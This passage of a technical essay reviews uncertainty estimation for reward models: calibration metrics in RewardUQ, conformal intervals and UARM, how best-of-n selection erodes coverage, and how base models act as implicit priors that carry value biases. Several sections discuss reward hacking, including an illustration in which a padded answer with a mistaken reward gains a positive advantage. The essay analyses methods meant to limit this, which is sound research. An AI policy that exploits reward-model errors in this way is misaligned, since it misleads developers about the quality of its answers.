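Confident correct predictions raise the score because they are useful for active learning and data filtering, and confident errors lower it because they are misleading. The constant 0.2 is a compromise between 0 and 1. If it were 0, the score would not depend on how often the model is right. If it were 1, the score would be the difference between the two rates, and a model without any uncertainty could do well through accuracy alone.

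For example, suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 comparisons, and is confident on 50 of the 80 correct ones and 5 of the 20 errors. Its score is 50/84 − 5/36 = 0.46. The table compares this model with three other invented models.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, informative intervals | 50 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 80% accurate, intervals of zero width | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
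| 80% accurate, extremely wide intervals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% accurate, intervals of zero width | 90 | 10 | 0.62 |

Very wide intervals rightly get a poor ranking score. But the model in the last row has the highest score without estimating uncertainty at all, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better uncertainty estimates.

### No method wins everywhere

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble did better after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods keep the language model frozen, and both improved a lot when that model was a Skywork reward model. On generic Qwen 3 models, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout, which fine-tune the language model and so depend less on its initial features.

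The researchers conclude that the size and initialisation of the base model matter more than the choice of method, and they think most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned as a reward model. Part of this effect comes from better accuracy. In their more detailed results, Skywork models had higher win rates as well as higher confident-true rates, and the table above shows how much accuracy alone can raise the score. The gains from size levelled off, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in the larger models.

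All four methods seem well calibrated. *RewardUQ*'s project page puts the expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.10 across configurations, and the expected bound calibration error (EBCE), which the researchers define for bounds, below 0.04. The paper says only that the errors typically stay below these values. Its main exception is the head ensemble on the generic 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, whose EBCE rises sharply, which the researchers suspect is due to overfitting. Small models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5, which makes a low ECE easy to achieve, and their more extreme probabilities were slightly overconfident.

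### What the bound calibration error measures

To calculate EBCE, the researchers turn the reward intervals into bounds on the probability that people prefer one answer. The lower bound uses the bottom of that answer's interval and the top of the other's. They sort the lower bounds into bins and compare each bin's average with how often people preferred the answer. A bin adds to the error only if its average lower bound is above that frequency. If the average is 0.60 and people preferred the answer 55% of the time, the bin adds 0.05 times its share of the predictions. If they preferred it 70% of the time, the bin adds nothing. Upper bounds give the same total, because every comparison counts in both orders.

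A model that gives bounds of 0 and 1 for every comparison therefore has a perfect EBCE. Intervals of zero width also score fairly well, since their EBCE is exactly half the ECE on data counted in both orders. The invented model in the first section, with an ECE of 0.04, would have an EBCE of 0.02 without any uncertainty estimate. Lowering its lower bounds by 0.10 would reduce the EBCE to zero.

EBCE can also be zero when every interval is wrong. Suppose a model gives an interval from 0.65 to 0.75 for each of 200 comparisons. People choose the first answer with probability 0.9 in half of them and 0.5 in the other half. No interval contains the true probability, so coverage is zero, but the overall frequency is 70% and neither bound is violated on average. Other measures would have trouble here too, because one label per comparison is not enough to determine the individual probabilities. With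 repeated labels, or an artificial labeller with known probabilities like Gleave and Irving's, researchers could count how many intervals contain the true probability.

The researchers also selected for calibration before they reported it. They tried up to 27 settings for each method and base model on about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, discarded those with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, and kept the one with the best ranking score. The limits were sensibly meant to ensure reasonable calibration, the ranking score prevents the selection of settings with very wide intervals, and the final test used different data. But the result shows that a developer can find well-calibrated settings by searching, which is a weaker claim than that the methods are well calibrated by default. And if ECE and EBCE on RewardBench reach 0.10 and 0.04, some models that met the limits on UltraFeedback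 exceeded them on new data.

The width of the intervals is also partly a choice. The researchers set β to 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. In a normal distribution, 95% of the probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean and 38% lies within half a standard deviation. The paper gives no reason for these values and no target coverage to check the intervals against.

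For the linear head, the researchers also leave out the factor p(1 − p) from the curvature matrix H. This factor is at most ¼, so leaving it out shrinks the standard deviation by at least half wherever the data outweigh the prior. With β = 0.5, the interval there extends at most a quarter of a proper posterior standard deviation on each side and would contain less than 20% of the probability. The bounds may still pass the EBCE test, because adding two separate reward intervals widens them.

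Their reason, less computation per update, is a good one in active learning, but this benchmark trains on fixed datasets and would need to compute H only once. The formulas also seem to use two different priors. Training minimises the average loss plus (α/2)‖θ‖², which with 62,000 comparisons corresponds to a prior precision of 62,000α, while H contains only α. If the code follows the formulas, the standard deviation of weights that the data don't constrain is about 250 times what the training loss implies.

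The researchers did not optimise a policy against any of the models. Reinforcement learning adds many other sources of variation, and they wanted to study the uncertainty estimates without these and with fewer resources. Their findings therefore cover ordinary answers and don't show whether the intervals widen for answers found by searching for high scores.

A more direct evaluation would report coverage and average width together, as *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) does for nominal 90% intervals in regression. Very wide intervals would then increase the average width, and very narrow ones would reduce coverage. Measuring coverage requires an observable quantity, such as a numerical rating, to compare with the intervals.

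### Coverage without a prior

Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage for any model, even a bad one, and needs no prior. Suppose a developer holds back 99 rated answers and computes the model's absolute error on each. For 90% intervals, she uses the 90th smallest error as the half-width around every new prediction. If a new answer comes from the same distribution as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the errors are sorted together, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023), a discussion of protein design, gives the same intuition.

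Formally, the guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 answers and the new one would not change their joint distribution. The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of 99 answers and over kinds of answer. Coverage varies from one set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and it may also vary between kinds of answer. For example, if the intervals contain 99% of ratings for ordinary answers but only 9% for the one in ten that are unusual, overall coverage is still 90%.

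With this method, an engineer can fit the straight line θx, which ignores friction, to the machine with friction and still get valid 90% intervals for new readings at efforts between 0.1 and 4, because the held-back errors include the effect of friction. But the method gives no interval for the machine's true efficiency. At x = 6, where the line predicts 3.4 and the machine produces 3.0, intervals of the same width would contain only about 54% of the readings.

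Conformal prediction is less useful for pairwise comparisons than for numerical ratings, where its intervals can be more informative. The outcome of a comparison is which answer wins, so a prediction can only be "A", "B" or "either". A model with 75% accuracy has to answer "either" often to reach 90% coverage.

### Conformal intervals for ratings

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses three datasets with such ratings: HelpSteer for helpfulness, UltraFeedback for overall quality and PKU-SafeRLHF for the severity of harm. Its method, UARM, adds to an existing reward model a small network trained to predict several quantiles of an answer's rating. The intervals are calibrated on 20% of the training data, held back for this purpose.

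Suppose the predicted quantiles at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% are 1, 3, 3.4, 4 and 5, which divide the scale into four pieces with equal predicted probability. The narrowest block of one piece runs from 3 to 3.4, the narrowest block of two neighbouring pieces from 3 to 4, and the narrowest block of three from 3 to 5. If the actual rating is 4.5, the answer gets a conformity score of 3, because three is the smallest number of pieces whose narrowest block contains the rating. Pan and colleagues compute this score for every held-back answer and find how many pieces are enough to contain the actual rating for 90% of them. A new answer gets the narrowest block with that number of pieces, so its interval is wide where the predicted quantiles are far apart.

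The coverage proof needs each block to contain the smaller ones, which holds if the rating distribution has a single peak. If the ratings have two peaks, such as when some people love an answer and others hate it, a block may not contain the smaller ones. For example, if the four pieces have widths 0.2, 2, 0.3 and 0.3, the narrowest piece is the first, but the narrowest adjacent pair is the last two, which leaves it out. The theorem on average coverage lists only exchangeability as a condition, so it overstates the guarantee for such answers.

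UARM's intervals cover individual ratings, so they also include aleatoric uncertainty and stay wide for answers on which people disagree. The intervals in *RewardUQ* are supposed to reflect only epistemic uncertainty about the reward, so comparing their widths directly with UARM's would be misleading.

Pan and colleagues compare methods by keeping the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measuring the prediction error on that half. The table gives the mean squared error for some of the methods.

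| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half chosen at random | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Basic conformal prediction | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Conformal prediction with quantiles | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

Basic conformal prediction normally gives every answer an interval of the same width, which would explain why it is only slightly better than random selection. The table measures how well each method ranks answers by uncertainty, and UARM is best on all three datasets. Making every interval ten times as wide would not change the ranking or the errors. Pan and colleagues set the nominal coverage at 90% but report neither the actual coverage nor the width. They also list a variational Bayesian last layer among the methods they compare, but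 their results contain no row for it.

The errors also depend on which answers each method keeps, because a low error is easier to get on ratings that vary little. On UltraFeedback, the reported errors and R² values imply that the ratings in the half that the ensemble kept had a variance of about 1.3, compared with 2.4 for dropout and 1.9 for UARM. The methods may also differ in their point predictions, so good uncertainty estimates may not be the only reason for a low error.

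*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) reports the coverage and width of conformal intervals around scores from language-model judges. Two quantile-based methods reached about 90% coverage on nearly every measure, but they had the widest intervals. On reasoning tasks, these were often wider than 3.8 points, nearly the whole range of a one-to-five scale. Other methods had narrower intervals but often fell below 85% coverage, and one reached only 73–74% on one reasoning dataset. Chance is unlikely to explain shortfalls that large unless the calibration set was tiny, so part of the procedure may not have met the conditions of the conformal coverage guarantee.

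### Choosing high scores breaks the guarantee

Coverage can fall quickly in Gao and colleagues' mild case, where the score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance. If both variances are 1, the score ± 1.645 contains the true quality of an ordinary answer 90% of the time. Coverage falls to about 50% for the highest-scoring of 64 answers and about 6% for the highest of 12,500. The reward model hasn't changed, but best-of-n selects answers with large positive errors, and the held-back answers did not go through that selection.

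A correct posterior doesn't have this problem. Given a score s, true quality has mean s/2 and standard deviation 0.71, so the interval s/2 ± 1.16 contains it 90% of the time whichever answer the developer picks. *Is novelty predictable?* makes the same distinction for proteins, where a valid conformal set depends on the algorithm that proposed the protein but the posterior for that protein does not. However, the posterior needs the right prior. The one here relies on knowing that quality and noise have equal variance, which no one knows for a real reward model.

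Training a policy causes the same kind of shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes this shift as one in which the new inputs depend on the training data, while the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed. A policy's answers depend on the ratings because the policy learns from a reward model trained on them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during policy optimisation could make their intervals less reliable.

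If the new distribution is close to the old one, part of the coverage guarantee still holds. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, so coverage can fall by at most that much. The distance is 0.25 for the best of two answers, which still guarantees 65% coverage, and 0.92 for the best of 64, which guarantees nothing. *C-GRPO* (2026) also derives a bound based on this distance, for intervals used in reinforcement learning. In its experiments, a model trained and calibrated on school math kept coverage well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This is encouraging, but it tests a change of subject, which is different from a search for answers that the reward model overrates.

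Another remedy gives more weight to the held-back answers that resemble the new ones. For best-of-n, the correct weight is an answer's probability after selection divided by its probability before. With n = 64, a thousand held-back answers are then worth about as much as 31 unweighted ones. With n = 12,500, they are worth less than one, because they probably include none as extreme as those the search finds.

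Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, warn that even corrected intervals lose their guarantee if the developer uses them to choose a policy, because the choice then depends on the calibration data. Their method starts from a policy known to be safe and uses its data to limit how much more likely a new policy can make any answer. This controls the average of a chosen loss, such as the rate of false claims, but does not produce reward intervals. The limit also directly restricts best-of-n search, which can make an answer up to n times as likely.

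UARM does use its intervals to train a policy. It modifies GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an "advantage", its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In Pan and colleagues' illustration, a padded answer with a mistaken reward of 20 raises the mean of four answers to 9. A good answer with a reward of 8 then gets a negative advantage, −0.15, while the padded one gets +1.66. UARM multiplies each advantage by

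S / (S + Nᵢ),

where S estimates the variance of true rewards in the group and Nᵢ is the noise variance implied by the width of answer i's interval. To get the noise standard deviation, Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645. A normal 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so their noise variance is four times too large and uncertain answers lose more influence than the theory intends. Their abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the prediction of ratings.

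In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a version of UARM. They note that UARM's factor can shrink an advantage but never reverse its sign, so the padded answer in the illustration would still have a positive advantage. Their own method can change the sign because it compares answers in pairs and gives less weight to pairs with wide intervals.

The coverage measurements come from an artificial task in which GPT-2 chooses one of ten words and a hidden rule gives each word a reward between 0.1 and 1. During training, new choices were repeatedly sampled from the current policy, and the calibration errors were reweighted to match. The table gives the coverage and width of nominal 90% intervals, averaged over all of training. The accuracy is the test accuracy of the checkpoint that did best on validation prompts.

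| Training method | Coverage | Average width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UARM, adapted | 94.4% | 0.43 | 20% |
| Best method using one number per interval | 93.0% | 0.37 | 32% |
| *Range-GRPO* | 93.1% | 0.36 | 39% |

Coverage stayed above 90% while the policy changed, which is better evidence than an offline test can give. But the intervals span about four of the ten possible rewards, and an average over all of training could hide lower coverage near the end. Lee and colleagues did not run the same task without reweighting, so coverage might have stayed high without it. Reweighting also used about 145,000 of the 229,000 responses sampled in the experiment. The policy had only ten words to choose from, so it could not find answers unlike any in the calibration data, whereas a language model can.

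On real reasoning problems, Lee and colleagues report accuracy but not coverage. UARM's average accuracy was 39.1% on math and 50.0% on other subjects, compared with 42.7% and 56.6% for *Range-GRPO*. They trained each method once and used their own implementation of UARM.

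## The pretrained language model as an implicit prior

Unlike conformal prediction, Bayesian calibration requires a prior, which an engineer can write down. For the machine with friction, she might give the efficiency a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.15, because similar machines have efficiencies from 0.4 to 1. A colleague who thinks this prior is too narrow can double the standard deviation, rerun the calibration and see whether the estimate changes.

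A developer who fine-tunes a language model into a reward model also starts with a prior, but mostly an unwritten one. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) comes closer than most papers to stating its prior. Its model outputs a distribution for the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and a term in the loss pulls this distribution towards a uniform one. If that term has a weight of 1, the best prediction for a pair in which the first answer won is 2/3, whereas the ordinary loss would push it towards 1.

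The uniform prior treats every pair of answers alike. How training on one pair affects predictions for another depends on the network, which starts as Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B. Hong and colleagues use the versions without post-training (the later training that turns a language model into an assistant) because post-training might have added biased preferences, but any bias from pretraining remains.

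### From starting weights to a Gaussian process

Let θ₀ be the network's weights before fine-tuning, y a prompt together with an answer, and J(y) the gradient of its reward at θ₀. For small changes in the weights,

r(y; θ) ≈ r(y; θ₀) + J(y)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

Suppose the change in each weight has an independent normal distribution with mean zero and precision α. Each reward is then a constant plus a weighted sum of normal variables, so the rewards of any set of answers are jointly normal, with

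E[r(y)] = r(y; θ₀) and Cov[r(y), r(y′)] = J(y)ᵀJ(y′) / α.

This prior is a Gaussian process whose mean is the starting network's output and whose kernel is the inner product of the network's gradients. The rewards of two answers have a high covariance if the same weight changes would raise both, so a comparison that raises one reward tends to raise the other. In physical calibration, an engineer controls these covariances by choosing a lengthscale, but here pretraining has largely determined them.

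Maddox, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks*, used this construction to adapt trained networks to new tasks. They centred the prior over the weights on zero instead of on the trained values, and considered the mean somewhat unimportant compared with the kernel. The whole prior, including its mean, matters more for a reward model, because best-of-n can find answers about which the comparisons give little information. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) derives that, for linearised networks with a Gaussian prior and likelihood, the posterior equals the prior wherever the data give no information, as happened with the weight v in the Laplace example.

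A network's starting weights can act as a prior when many solutions fit the training data equally well. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) points out that good optimisation should end at the same solution wherever it starts, apart from local minima with the same training loss. This exception applies to a linearised network with more weights than comparisons, which has many solutions with the same loss. Plain gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients of the training comparisons and leaves them unchanged in all other directions. For example, with two weights and a training gradient of (1, 0), a network that starts at (0, 3) still has a second weight of 3 when training ends.

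*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks* (2025) shows that an infinitely wide network can be trained to give exactly the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with any function m as its prior mean. To do this, a developer subtracts the network's initial output, adds m and trains with a suitable penalty. The developer could therefore set the prior mean to zero for every answer, but the kernel would still come from the network.

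### What each method takes from the base model

Most reward models get a new final layer with random weights, so their starting rewards are arbitrary. For example, Hong and colleagues draw each of the d weights for an output from a normal distribution with variance 1/(d + 1). If the features have a typical size of 1, the starting reward has a standard deviation of about 1. The mean of the Gaussian process therefore contains no useful information about people's preferences, and pretraining affects the prior mainly through the kernel.

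A Bayesian last layer gives the reward a Gaussian process prior with mean zero and kernel zᵀz′/α, so the base model contributes only the features z.

In an adapter BA, B usually starts at zero and A is random, so the network starts out unchanged. Changing A has no effect while B is zero, and the gradient for B is the gradient for the full matrix multiplied by Aᵀ, which is a random projection. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, prove that a large enough adapter roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, so it has about the same kernel as full fine-tuning. (The Laplace approximation takes its gradients at the trained weights instead, so its kernel also depends on the comparisons.)

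Ensemble members fine-tuned from one base model share its features. Members with different pretraining seeds have different kernels, so their spread includes the part of the uncertainty about the prior that depends on the seed.

### How linear is fine-tuning?

The Gaussian process describes fine-tuning only if the network stays close to its linear approximation. Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using 16 or 64 examples per label. They counted fine-tuning as kernel-like if it met these conditions:

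- Predictions from the fixed kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned network's performance.
- The linearised network recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel changed little during training.

Eight of the 14 tasks met them consistently. With 16 examples per label, the kernel reached 88.3% accuracy in classifying film reviews by sentiment, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning, but only 56.0% in classifying questions by type, where fine-tuning reached 80.3%.

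These results relied on prompts that turned each task into filling in a missing word. When Malladi and colleagues used a new classification layer without a prompt, the kernel scored as much as 16 points below fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been 3 points with a prompt. In their theory, fine-tuning stays nearly linear if the pretrained network can almost solve the task already, and they note that a network with a random final layer, such as the usual reward model, can't meet this condition.

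More recent work is somewhat encouraging. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites empirical support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026), Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues added to the loss the penalty (α/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which corresponds to the Gaussian prior above. They trained adapters on RoBERTa-base and measured how far the fine-tuned model's outputs were from those of the linearised network.

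| Penalty α | Gap, grammar task | Accuracy | Gap, sentiment task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty keeps fine-tuning closer to linear. That holds for strong penalties, but on the sentiment task a weak penalty gave a larger gap than no penalty did.

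Their procedure also departs from the Gaussian prior because it penalizes a weight only when the training loss is already pulling that weight back towards its starting value. At the peak of the posterior, the loss pushes each weight away from its starting value as hard as the penalty pulls it back, so the procedure would switch the penalty off there and the weights would keep moving. Their theory covers squared loss, and neither group trained a reward model. The Gaussian process is therefore a good way to understand how a base model can act as a prior, but it may predict a particular reward model's scores poorly.

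### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated what this prior contains. They build on their earlier method of scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question, which finds the best and worst one-token answers without sampling. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". A second reward model, made by the same developer and trained on the same comparisons but based on Meta's Llama, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

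The new study tested ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To limit computation, the main analysis scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled and validated. One lists words for agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "ability"), and for communion, the forming of relationships ("family", "friends"). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

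When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so a general tendency to score certain words highly can't explain the difference. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). With normal distributions, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

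The difference also appears among the top ten tokens of the shared vocabulary. On average, the Gemma-based models had 5 communion tokens and no agency tokens in the top ten, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens.

The second dictionary gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher as the best thing, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. For the worst thing, only the difference in care clearly reversed. A model that ranks authority words relatively high as both the best and the worst thing may simply give those words high scores in general.

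Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion, so differences between the two groups could also come from size. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the language models directly, using the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. The pretrained-only versions include the Llama model that Hong and colleagues use, so starting from a model without post-training doesn't remove this difference.

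### The difference between two language models as a reward

As the last section showed, the implied reward of a policy π trained from an original model π₀ is λ log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. Christian and colleagues apply this formula to two unrelated models, with Gemma as π₀ and Llama as π. The result is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama through training.

The raw formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. If Gemma gives a meaningless token a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁹, the log ratio is 6.9. If Gemma gives "Freedom" 1.2% and Llama gives it 30%, the log ratio is only 3.2. Christian and colleagues fix this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

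½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability and q is Llama's. "Freedom" then scores 0.50 and the meaningless token practically zero. To check the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure ranked those ten words at the top.

This table compares Llama 3.2 3B with three sizes of Gemma 2, using the original question about the greatest thing ever.

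| Gemma 2 parameters | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

Across 21 pairs of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", and "Love" was always one of the two lowest tokens. Christian and colleagues also report that the gap generally grows with model size, but this growth may be weak evidence about values. If Llama gives "Freedom" 30%, the three scores in the table correspond to Gemma probabilities of about 1.2%, 0.12% and 0.005%. All three versions of Gemma would almost never answer "Freedom", yet the score more than doubles.

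### How much preference data it takes

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used rank-32 adapters, with the same settings and data for both. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection called Unified Feedback.

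On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved checkpoint and narrowed early in training. The Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" rose, as did the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families", so the comparisons did move the two models towards each other. But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, after roughly 51,000 comparisons at 16 per step. The 26,000 comparisons in the dataset that had not yet been used hardly changed the gap.

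In the linear theory, only comparisons that bear on agency and communion should keep reducing the difference between base models. The plateau could therefore arise because the remaining difference lies mostly in directions that the Skywork comparisons don't test. A falling learning rate could also produce it.

More data did reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma on Unified Feedback, and Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. They plot the remaining gaps as word ranks and don't give effect sizes for these runs, so the reduction is hard to compare with the d of 0.4 for the ten public models. They also trained only one model per base in each setting, so it is unclear how much a different seed would change the gap.

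Two exceptions suggest that 100,000 comparisons are not always enough. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and still differed from the Llama-based one after 106,000 comparisons. Two public reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed greatly. Those models keep the original next-word layer and use an extra loss term to preserve the language model's abilities, which may also preserve its biases.

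One-word answers are an extreme case because people mostly compare full replies, so the comparisons contain little direct evidence about them. They therefore reveal the prior well but are less informative about how much base models matter for ordinary answers. Christian and colleagues note that their earlier searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens showed similar patterns.

### Why one posterior cannot reveal another base model's values

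Suppose comparisons have established that a detailed answer scores exactly 1 higher than a vague one. Before training, this difference had mean zero and variance 1/α, and so did the difference between "Freedom" and "Love". The covariance of the two differences was 0.5/α in one base model and −0.5/α in the other.

The posterior mean for "Freedom" over "Love" is then 0.5 with the first base model and −0.5 with the second. The same comparison has produced opposite values. But the posterior variance is

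1/α − (0.5/α)² / (1/α) = 0.75/α

for both, because the formula squares the covariance and its sign disappears. A developer who works with only one of these models can't tell from its variance that the other would have reversed the preference.

Whether the interval is wide enough to include the other model's value depends on α:

| Prior precision α | Posterior means | Standard deviation with either base model | Standard deviation allowing for both |
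|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.53 |

The last column gives the uncertainty for someone who considers the two base models equally credible. It adds the variance between their means, 0.25, to the variance within each. This makes little difference with α = 1, but it triples the uncertainty with α = 25. A vague enough prior would therefore protect the developer. But she usually tunes α on comparisons like those in the training data, and in this example the comparison about detail is equally compatible with both base models.

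An engineer faces a similar problem with the lengthscale of δ, and can rerun the calibration with several values. Similarly, researchers can train reward models from several base models and compare them. Published work on uncertainty rarely does this, and Christian and colleagues compared base models but didn't estimate uncertainty. A direct test would compute Laplace or ensemble intervals for the Llama-based model's reward differences, put the two models' rewards on a common scale, and count how often the intervals contain the Gemma-based model's values. Even wide agreement between base models would not rule out an error common to all language models trained on web text.

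### Fewer labels

The same prior also lets reward models learn from so little data. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a network with 125 million weights to 89% accuracy on a sentiment task using only 32 labelled sentences. For reward models, *RewardUQ* found that the initialisation mattered more than the choice of uncertainty method.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tried to turn pretraining into an explicit prior. They continued pretraining an image network and fitted a normal distribution to its weights along the way. They then multiplied the covariance by a constant, because the best weights for a new task can be uncertain even when the best weights for pretraining are not. They chose the constant on held-out data and found that a prior that was too narrow did much more harm than one that was too wide.

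The table gives results for labelling image regions, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions. All three methods use a pretrained network of the same size (ResNet-50).

| Method | PASCAL VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Bayesian, prior not learned from pretraining | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| Bayesian, learned prior | 74.2% | 76.5% |

On image classification, the learned prior helped most with intermediate amounts of data, and the methods' results became more similar as the number of labels grew. Ten posterior samples clearly outperformed an ensemble of ten networks fine-tuned from the same starting point, whose predictions were too similar.

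The shape of the prior also mattered. A prior with the same mean but equal variance in every direction gave consistently lower accuracy, and most of the benefit came from a few dominant directions. The Laplace approximation over adapters uses this weaker kind of prior, with a single α shared by all weights. A developer could save and publish a learned prior and test wider versions of it, as an engineer would, but she couldn't tell from its covariance matrix what it implies about love and freedom.

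### Does a low effective dimension restore the comparison?

If only a few directions matter, a reward model might resemble a simulator with a few constants after all. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few are enough. They froze the pretrained weights θ₀ and set

θ = θ₀ + Pu,

where u contains d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads them over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The table gives their estimates, from a version that also learns a scale for each layer, for two tasks that ask whether two texts mean the same. The first has about 3,700 training examples and the second 363,000.

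| Language model | Sentence pairs | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, so 207 is remarkably low. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues more recently found a hint of the same thing. In their experiments, the kernel for 32 training examples almost always had an eigenvalue close to zero. This means that fine-tuning can barely change at least one combination of outputs, but it doesn't show how many combinations matter.

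With 207 uncertain numbers, computing the posterior would be much easier, and a long MCMC run would be feasible. The data would usually outweigh the prior on u. If each comparison measures a reward difference with a noise variance of 5, as in the last-layer example, the average posterior variance for familiar comparisons is about 5d/n. With d = 207 and n = 46,000, the standard deviation is about 0.15, which is small enough to be useful.

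However, 90% of full accuracy is a loose standard for a reward model. If full fine-tuning reaches 70% on comparisons, the threshold is 63%, and guessing gets 50%. A small model at the threshold has only 13 of the 20 points that full fine-tuning gains over guessing. The directions it leaves out could also matter more for the unusual answers that best-of-n finds than for the test set.

The 207 numbers also differ from physical constants because their meaning depends on the choice of P and the base model. Two laboratories can estimate the same spring's stiffness with different instruments and compare their results. Another random P would give 207 different numbers, perhaps with the same accuracy, and another base model would change what each number does. The posterior over u treats θ₀ as known exactly, although Christian and colleagues' results show that replacing it can change which values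 a reward model favours. Schenk and colleagues also fixed most of their simulator's parameters when they calibrated the other four, but they took the fixed values from earlier experiments that other researchers can check and repeat.

Low dimension therefore makes the computation resemble physical calibration, but it doesn't make the prior easier to defend and may make the problem harder to notice. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension falls as pretraining continues and tends to be lower in larger models. By the formula above, a better base model would then give a narrower posterior from the same comparisons. But more of the reward model's behavior would come from θ₀, and the posterior leaves out the uncertainty in θ₀.

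## When annotators disagree and the choice model is wrong

The posteriors described so far also assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. They include uncertainty about the rewards, but not about whether people choose between two answers as the model assumes, based on a single reward difference plus random noise.

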